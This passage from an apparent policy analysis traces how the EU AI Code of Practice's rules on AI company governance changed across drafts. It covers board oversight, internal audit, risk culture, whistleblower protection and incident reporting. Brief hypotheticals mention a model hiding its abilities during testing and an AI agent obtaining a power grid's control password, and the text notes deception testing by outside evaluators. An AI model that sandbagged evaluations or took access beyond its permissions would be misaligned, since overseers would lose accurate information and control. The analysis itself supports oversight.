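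This flexibility is defensible because some AI developers have unusual structures. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, can elect and remove some of the company's directors. But a board can normally replace senior executives, while an advisory council may only be able to criticize them. Measure 8.1 does not require the substitute body to have any power over executives, and it sets no test of independence. A company could therefore assign oversight to a council that understands the risks well but cannot stop a release.

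GovAI's work on boards is a possible source of this wording. Schuett wrote a 2023 paper on AI ethics boards with Carlier and Anka Reuel, the other vice-chair of Working Group 4. This is a closer personal link than Anderljung's post at GovAI, but it is weak evidence that the work influenced the clause. In the internal audit article, Schuett treats ethics boards as an outside check that complements internal audit, not as a replacement for the company's board. The drafters explained that companies have different structures, which is enough to explain the change.

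### Internal audit in the drafts

In a version of the article prepared for the journal *Risk Analysis*, Schuett noted that the AI Act had no rules on internal audit but that the coming Code might. Under KPI 14.2 of the Code's second draft, larger companies would have an internal audit function that reported directly to the directors responsible for overseeing risk, to give them independent evidence.

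Oliver and colleagues also included a minimum standard for the information available to the board. Directors would have access to at least everything the company documented for the AI Office or national authorities to request. The final Code has no such minimum. Measure 8.2 only lists "access to information and knowledge" among the resources that people with assigned responsibilities should receive.

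The drafters made the internal audit provision more specific in the third draft, then less specific again. They deleted the reference to professional standards and the sentence that made internal audit organisationally independent of the executives. That independence distinguishes internal audit, in the professional sense, from any other check by a company's own staff. The drafters also allowed "a relevant sub-committee" to provide assurance instead of a head of internal audit, though the assurance still has to go to the board or another independent body.

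The final text gives "a Chief Audit Executive, a Head of Internal Audit" as examples of who might be responsible. Schuett's article has the same two titles in the same order, but this is almost no evidence that the drafters used it. He credits the titles to the Institute of Internal Auditors, which the drafters had cited themselves.

### Annual assessments instead of six-monthly ones

The drafters distinguished between the adequacy of a company's Framework, meaning whether it is good enough for the risks, and the company's adherence to it. In the second draft, companies would assess adequacy within four weeks of notifying the AI Office about a model, or every six months if that came sooner. They would assess adherence six months after placing a model on the market. Both results would go to the board.

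Many stakeholders, especially AI companies, objected that this would create too much paperwork for too little reduction in risk. They particularly disliked the adherence assessment and preferred that reviews follow important changes rather than a fixed schedule. In response, the *Third Draft* removed the separate adherence assessment and moved to a 12-month review cycle, with an earlier review after material changes.

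They kept a further assessment for each new model, due within four weeks of notification, to check that the company could handle the model safely and securely. The general assessment was meant to ensure that safeguards would be ready in time, since some may take up to a year to put in place. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, called for the per-model assessment to be removed. According to the submission, companies would usually have to provide the information before they had finished training the model, which would give a "premature, incomplete, and misleading picture". The final Code has no separate assessment of this kind.

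Although some changes favoured the companies, the final Measure 1.3 is stricter than the third draft in one important way, because it restores the check on past adherence. Companies must record each time they did not follow the Framework and why, and must plan how to fix the problem if it could recur.

A review must take place before the 12 months are up if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that its Framework, or its adherence to it, "has been or will be materially undermined". Examples include serious incidents and near misses, even those involving another company's similar model. This trigger matters because major models come out roughly every 110 days, according to an estimate cited in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). At that pace, there would be about three releases between annual reviews. But the company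 is the first to judge whether it has grounds for an earlier review.

The board's role also became less clear. In the third draft, the board or another independent body would receive each assessment within five business days of completion. Samwald and colleagues left that deadline out of Measure 1.3, and Measure 8.1 mentions board approval of the assessment only as an example for smaller companies.

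### External evaluation of models

Outside assessment was a governance measure in the first three drafts of the Code. In the final version, it is in Appendix 3.5, among the technical rules for evaluating models. The move makes sense because an outside team that tests a model's hacking ability learns little about whether the company's board receives honest reports.

Some stakeholders wanted mandatory testing by outsiders. AI companies told the drafters that there were too few qualified evaluators and that a strict requirement could turn into approval before release. Oliver and colleagues compromised. A company would need outside assessors if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the model itself.

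The drafters kept the exception for comparable models but changed what happens when a company cannot find an evaluator. In the second draft, the company could rely on its own assessment and explain why. Under the final text, it must also account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days.

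The submission in the German lobby register argued that outside assessment should be voluntary, because Recital 114 of the AI Act allows either internal or external testing. The drafters did not make it entirely voluntary. They also defined an "independent external" evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. The final Code therefore defines independence more precisely for people who test models than for internal auditors.

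*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that industry participation shaped the Code "to a significant extent". That fits the drafters' account of the longer assessment cycle, but it does not explain every deletion. The lobby register submission, for instance, contains no objection to risk committees or internal audit. Other companies may have objected to them, or the drafters may have cut those details just to shorten the text.

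### What companies do in practice

As of 2024, Schuett found no public sign that frontier developers had a board risk committee, a Chief Risk Officer or an internal audit function, though he noted that they might have kept such arrangements private or used other names for them. OpenAI's board could, however, overrule senior management on certain decisions under the company's Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Google DeepMind had a Responsibility and Safety Council, which focused mostly on upholding the company's ethics principles. These board powers are of limited use if directors depend on executives to tell them when to use them.

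In December 2025, five months after the final Code, Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence of independent assurance of companies' overall governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Developers did have outside organizations do narrower checks. METR and Apollo Research tested models for dangerous capabilities and deception, Irregular tested their hacking abilities, and other firms certified the companies' security.

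Gomez and colleagues wrote their paper to inform guidance on Commitment 8 of the Code. It addresses the practical questions that Schuett had left open and compares audits at three levels. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they are expensive and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around safeguards. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, stay valid longer. Audits of governance cost the least and stay valid longest, because decision rights and reporting lines rarely change. Gomez and colleagues based these ratings on their own judgement, since there were no audits of frontier developers to measure.

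They favour a permanent head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists. The head can control who sees sensitive material such as model weights, while the specialists add credibility and scarce skills. Outsourcing the whole team might make it more independent but would increase the security risk, whereas management could more easily influence a fully in-house team. The final Code leaves this choice to the company, because Measure 8.1 provides only for internal assurance and, "as appropriate", external assurance.

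## Risk culture and the freedom to raise concerns

Risk officers and internal auditors depend on staff to tell them about problems. An engineer who finds that a model behaves dangerously may keep quiet if the last person to delay a release lost a promotion over it. The drafters addressed this problem under "risk culture", the shared habits and incentives that determine how staff notice, discuss and act on risk.

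Bank supervisors took up the idea after the 2007–2008 crisis. The Financial Stability Board (2014), an international body that coordinates financial regulation, called weak risk culture "a root cause of the global financial crisis". Its guidance describes risk culture as an institution's "norms, attitudes and behaviours" towards risk. In a sound culture, staff recognise risks that exceed what the institution has chosen to accept, and report them to someone who can act in time. The Board chose not to define a "target" culture for every bank to copy.

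### Risk culture and safety culture

Safety culture is an older idea. An expert group that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced the term in its 1986 review of the Chernobyl accident and defined it in a 1991 report, INSAG-4. In a plant with a good safety culture, safety is an overriding priority and safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance". According to INSAG-4, individual workers should have a questioning attitude, take a rigorous and prudent approach, and communicate well. Aviation has a similar tradition, which particularly emphasizes reporting mistakes so that other crews can learn from them.

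The two ideas differ on how much risk is right. A bank earns money by taking risks, so a sound risk culture keeps risk-taking within limits the board has chosen. A nuclear operator puts safety first because it earns nothing from the chance of a meltdown.

Measure 8.3 of the final Code follows the banking sector's approach to risk culture. It commits Signatories to ensuring that the people responsible for systemic risk take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to it. The *Third Draft* stated more explicitly that these people should be neither inappropriately risk-seeking, nor risk-ignorant, nor risk-averse.

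Ashby, Power and Palermo (2014) defended this kind of balance in their response to the Board's consultation, *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture*. They argued that taking too little risk can do as much damage as taking too much, because a bank that never takes risks cannot lend. They also accepted that society may want less risk than a company's directors do. Their argument is weaker for systemic risk from AI, where the company collects the revenue and the public bears much of the harm.

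The Code has separate rules on whether a model's risks are acceptable, so the word "balanced" does not by itself permit a dangerous release. But companies decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable, as CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. Their attitude to risk therefore affects the limits they set as well as how closely staff follow them.

### The match with banking guidance

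Risk culture first appeared in the second draft, where Oliver and colleagues encouraged Signatories to promote a healthy risk culture and described it in one sentence. Much of that sentence matches the four indicators in the Financial Stability Board's guidance, listed in Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB framework for assessing risk culture and progress report on enhanced supervision* (2014).

| Financial Stability Board, 2014 | Second draft | Final Measure 8.3 |
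|---|---|---|
| Tone from the top | "setting the tone from the top" | "setting the tone for a healthy systemic risk culture from the top" |
| Accountability | Not in the sentence on culture | Not among the indicators |
| Effective communication and challenge | "allowing effective communication and challenge" | "allowing clear communication and challenge" |
| Incentives | "appropriate incentives to discourage excessive risk-taking" | Incentives and staff independence "to discourage excessive systemic-risk-taking" |

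Three of the Board's four headings appear in the second draft, in the same order. The missing one, accountability, was the subject of the rest of the commitment, so the drafters did not need to repeat it.

"Tone from the top" by itself is weak evidence of where the Code's wording came from, because the IRM (2012), a professional body for risk managers, had already used the phrase to describe a good risk culture. "Effective communication and challenge" is more distinctive. The Financial Stability Board (2013) called this indicator "Effective challenge" in its consultation document and added communication only in the final guidance of 2014. The Code's wording therefore probably goes back to the 2014 text, directly or through a later document that copied it.

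The European Banking Authority's 2021 guidelines on internal governance are one such document. They use the same four headings, so the wording does not show which of the two texts the drafters used. A banking origin is very likely, but it is an inference, because the governance sections of the drafts cite neither the Board nor the Authority. Oliver and colleagues said only that they were responding to stakeholders who had suggested "fostering a healthy risk culture", and one of those stakeholders may have supplied the sentence.

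The *Third Draft* would have presumed that companies had a healthy risk culture if they followed ISO/IEC 23894 together with parts of ISO 31000, or the "Govern 4" section of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's section calls for a "safety-first mindset", which is closer to safety culture than to anything in the banking guidance. The final measure omits all of these references.

GovAI is a much less likely source here than for the division of roles. Schuett's earlier papers are mainly about roles and reporting lines, although he suggested internal audit as a contact for whistleblowers. None of the statements in GovAI's expert survey was about risk culture.

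### What Measure 8.3 commits companies to

Promoting a healthy risk culture became a commitment in the third draft, with five signs of what it looks like. Samwald and colleagues expanded these to seven indicators in the final text:

- Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the company's Framework to staff.
- Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk.
- Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessments.
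- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the Framework.
- Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on the reports.
- The company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find.
- The company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

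Both earlier versions suggested rewards for cautious behaviour and for flagging risks internally. The final text drops this useful idea and mentions incentives without giving an example. It does add independence for the staff who assess risks, which should help them reach conclusions that the research division dislikes.

An independent risk team may hear about problems later, though, if it only watches from outside. Many of the risk managers whom Ashby and colleagues interviewed found that business managers were more open with them when the two worked as partners. This matters for AI companies because the researchers who build a model are often the first to see it do something strange.

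The seven indicators are only "examples", and the drafters linked them with "and/or". A company could therefore skip the staff survey, or run one and get poor results, without automatically breaching the measure. To show a breach, the AI Office would have to argue that the company had not promoted a healthy culture at all, or that its measures were not "appropriate", which the Code's glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. That requires judging the whole company, which is harder than checking whether it sent a report on time.

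Signatories must keep track of their risk-management processes and key decisions so that they can give the AI Office evidence of adherence on request. They also accept that the Code should be read in light of its purpose, which would make it harder to defend a culture programme that existed only on paper. But a company that never surveyed its staff would have no survey results to provide.

The vagueness also creates uncertainty for companies. Unlike Measure 8.1, on the allocation of roles, Measure 8.3 does not describe a detailed arrangement that is presumed to comply. A company that satisfies all seven indicators would have a strong case for compliance, but no guarantee that it would be found compliant.

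### Whistleblower protection

Under Measure 19 of the first draft, published by the European Commission, Signatories would set up reporting channels, protect the people who used them, and tell employees about the AI Office's complaints mailbox once it existed.

Commitment 18 of the second draft was much longer. Oliver and colleagues summarised the main duties in the EU's Whistleblower Directive and added six KPIs, including anonymous channels for concerns about models with systemic risk, records of the reports received, and data on how quickly the company responded. A regulator could have used the KPIs to check whether a channel worked.

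Stakeholders then objected that a summary might diverge from the Directive and create legal uncertainty. The *Third Draft* moved the summary to a possible recital and kept a short commitment not to retaliate against workers who gave the authorities information about systemic risks. The director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, called the protections "seemingly stripped back".

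In the final Code, even the ban on retaliation is only one indicator of a healthy risk culture. Suppose a company dismisses an engineer for telling the AI Office that a model had hidden its abilities during testing. This would have been a plain breach of Commitment II.13 in the third draft, but under the final text the AI Office has to argue that the dismissal shows a failure to promote a healthy risk culture. One proven case of retaliation would be good evidence of that, but the company could respond by pointing to its surveys, training and reporting channels.

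The new wording is broader in some ways. It covers "any person" who got information through work for the company, which can include contractors, and it mentions "publishing" information as well as providing it to the authorities. But the sentence is ambiguous, and a company could argue that it covers only disclosures to authorities.

The Directive applies whatever the Code says, and a recital in the final text confirms this. Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to reports of infringements of the Act. Its main requirements are:

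- Companies with at least 50 workers must have confidential internal channels and an impartial person or department to handle reports.
- They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.
- Workers may go directly to the authorities. They may also go public in some circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public.
- Employers may not retaliate. If a whistleblower suffers some harm at work after making a report, the employer has to prove that it had another, justified reason.

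This last rule gives a dismissed engineer a much better position in court than the AI Office has under Measure 8.3. The Directive's ban on retaliation applies to employers of any size, and its threshold of 50 employees concerns internal reporting channels. The drafters, however, said that stakeholders were worried about companies with fewer than 50 employees, which they understood the Directive not to cover.

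The Directive leaves two larger gaps. It protects people who report breaches of the law, but an engineer may be worried about a model that is dangerous but breaks no rule. It also applies through the national laws of EU member states, so it may offer little to someone employed in San Francisco. The Code's indicator covers risks as well as breaches and has no geographical limit, so its weak legal status matters.

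### Near misses and root causes

A near miss is an event that almost became a serious incident. An AI agent might obtain the password to a power company's control system and stop only because the password had expired. Airlines and nuclear plants study near misses because they are far more common than accidents and reveal weaknesses before anyone is hurt. In the United States, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976 and shares the lessons without naming the people involved.

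Sub-Measure 18.1 of the Code's first draft had companies report both serious incidents and near misses to the AI Office, although the main measure mentioned only serious incidents. Oliver and colleagues noticed the mismatch and resolved it by saying only that they "encouraged" near-miss reporting. Under the third draft, a report on a serious incident would include any known near misses that preceded the incident.

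The final version is weaker still as a reporting rule. Samwald and colleagues list what an incident report should contain, and mention near misses only as an example of patterns that might be connected to the incident. A company that has a near miss but no serious incident does not have to report it separately.

Near misses have more effect elsewhere in the Code. Companies take them into account when identifying risks, and a near miss can trigger an early review of the Framework. It can also oblige a company to update its Model Report, the document that justifies a model's release, if it materially undermines that justification. The AI Office gets access to the update within five business days after the update is confirmed. The Office may therefore learn of an important near miss, but only after the company has decided that it matters.

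Near misses at other companies with similar models count too, but the Code has no scheme like NASA's for informing companies about them. The AI Office can pass on what it knows, but that will mostly be about serious incidents.

GovAI's survey included a statement that AI companies should report accidents and near misses to governments and to one another. Anderljung co-authored the survey and so knew the proposal, but this is only weak evidence of a link because near-miss reporting is well established in other industries.

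Root cause analysis comes from the same tradition. Investigators work backwards from the harm and keep asking what made each step possible, until they find something the organisation can fix. The Code has included this analysis in incident reports since the second draft. Under Measure 9.2 of the final Code, it describes the model outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed.

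Companies do not have to include the analysis in their initial report, which is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. This makes sense because explaining an incident usually takes longer than noticing one. They add the analysis when it is available, in updates at least every four weeks, and must include it in a final report no later than 60 days after resolving the incident.

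The required analysis is mostly technical. If criminals got around a model's filters and used it to attack a hospital, the company would have to explain how they did it. But a tester might have reported the same weakness a month earlier, and a manager might have ignored the report to meet a release date. An accident investigator would treat the manager's decision as a cause. In the Code, it fits only under the more general "chain of events", and a company could easily leave it out. The Code puts risk culture and incident analysis in separate commitments, and Measure 9.2 does not require companies to consider whether their culture contributed to an incident.

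### How far culture can be measured

Ashby and colleagues studied risk culture at British banks and insurers for 18 months, holding more than 60 interviews, focus groups and workshops. They concluded that staff surveys and similar tools give "only indirect observations of behaviour at best". Some organisations told them that regulators rewarded good paperwork, so one company could appear to have a worse culture than another simply because it documented less. Creating records could even leave staff less time for the behaviour the records were supposed to show.

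The Financial Stability Board nevertheless kept documentation in its final guidance, and told supervisors to consider how willing an institution is to document what supports its risk culture. Supervisors have to rely on something they can see. Ashby and his co-authors did not want supervisors to ignore culture, and they welcomed employee surveys as one kind of evidence among several. Their study shows how people in financial companies experienced attempts to measure culture, but it did not test whether the results predicted failures.

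Research on workplace safety comes closer to such a test. Beus and colleagues (2010) combined earlier studies of injuries and safety climate, as measured by surveys of safety attitudes. Each predicted the other, but past injuries predicted an organisation's survey results better than the results predicted later injuries. A good score may therefore partly reflect that nothing has gone wrong yet. This is a particular problem for frontier AI companies, whose worst risks are events that have never happened.

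The evidence for reporting channels is more encouraging. Stubben and Welch (2020) found that US companies with more reports in their internal whistleblowing systems had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This supports the drafters' decision to treat an actively used channel as a good sign, which a regulator might otherwise take as proof of trouble. But the finding is a correlation, and lawsuits are a poor proxy for catastrophic risk. If the AI Office started counting reports, companies could also encourage trivial ones to raise the number.

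Surveys and report counts are therefore more useful for deciding what to investigate than for proving a breach. If the number of staff who feel able to object fell suddenly, for instance, the AI Office would have good reason to ask questions. It could then pick a few serious concerns and follow each from the first report to the final decision, checking who saw it, what they did about it and what happened to the person who raised it.
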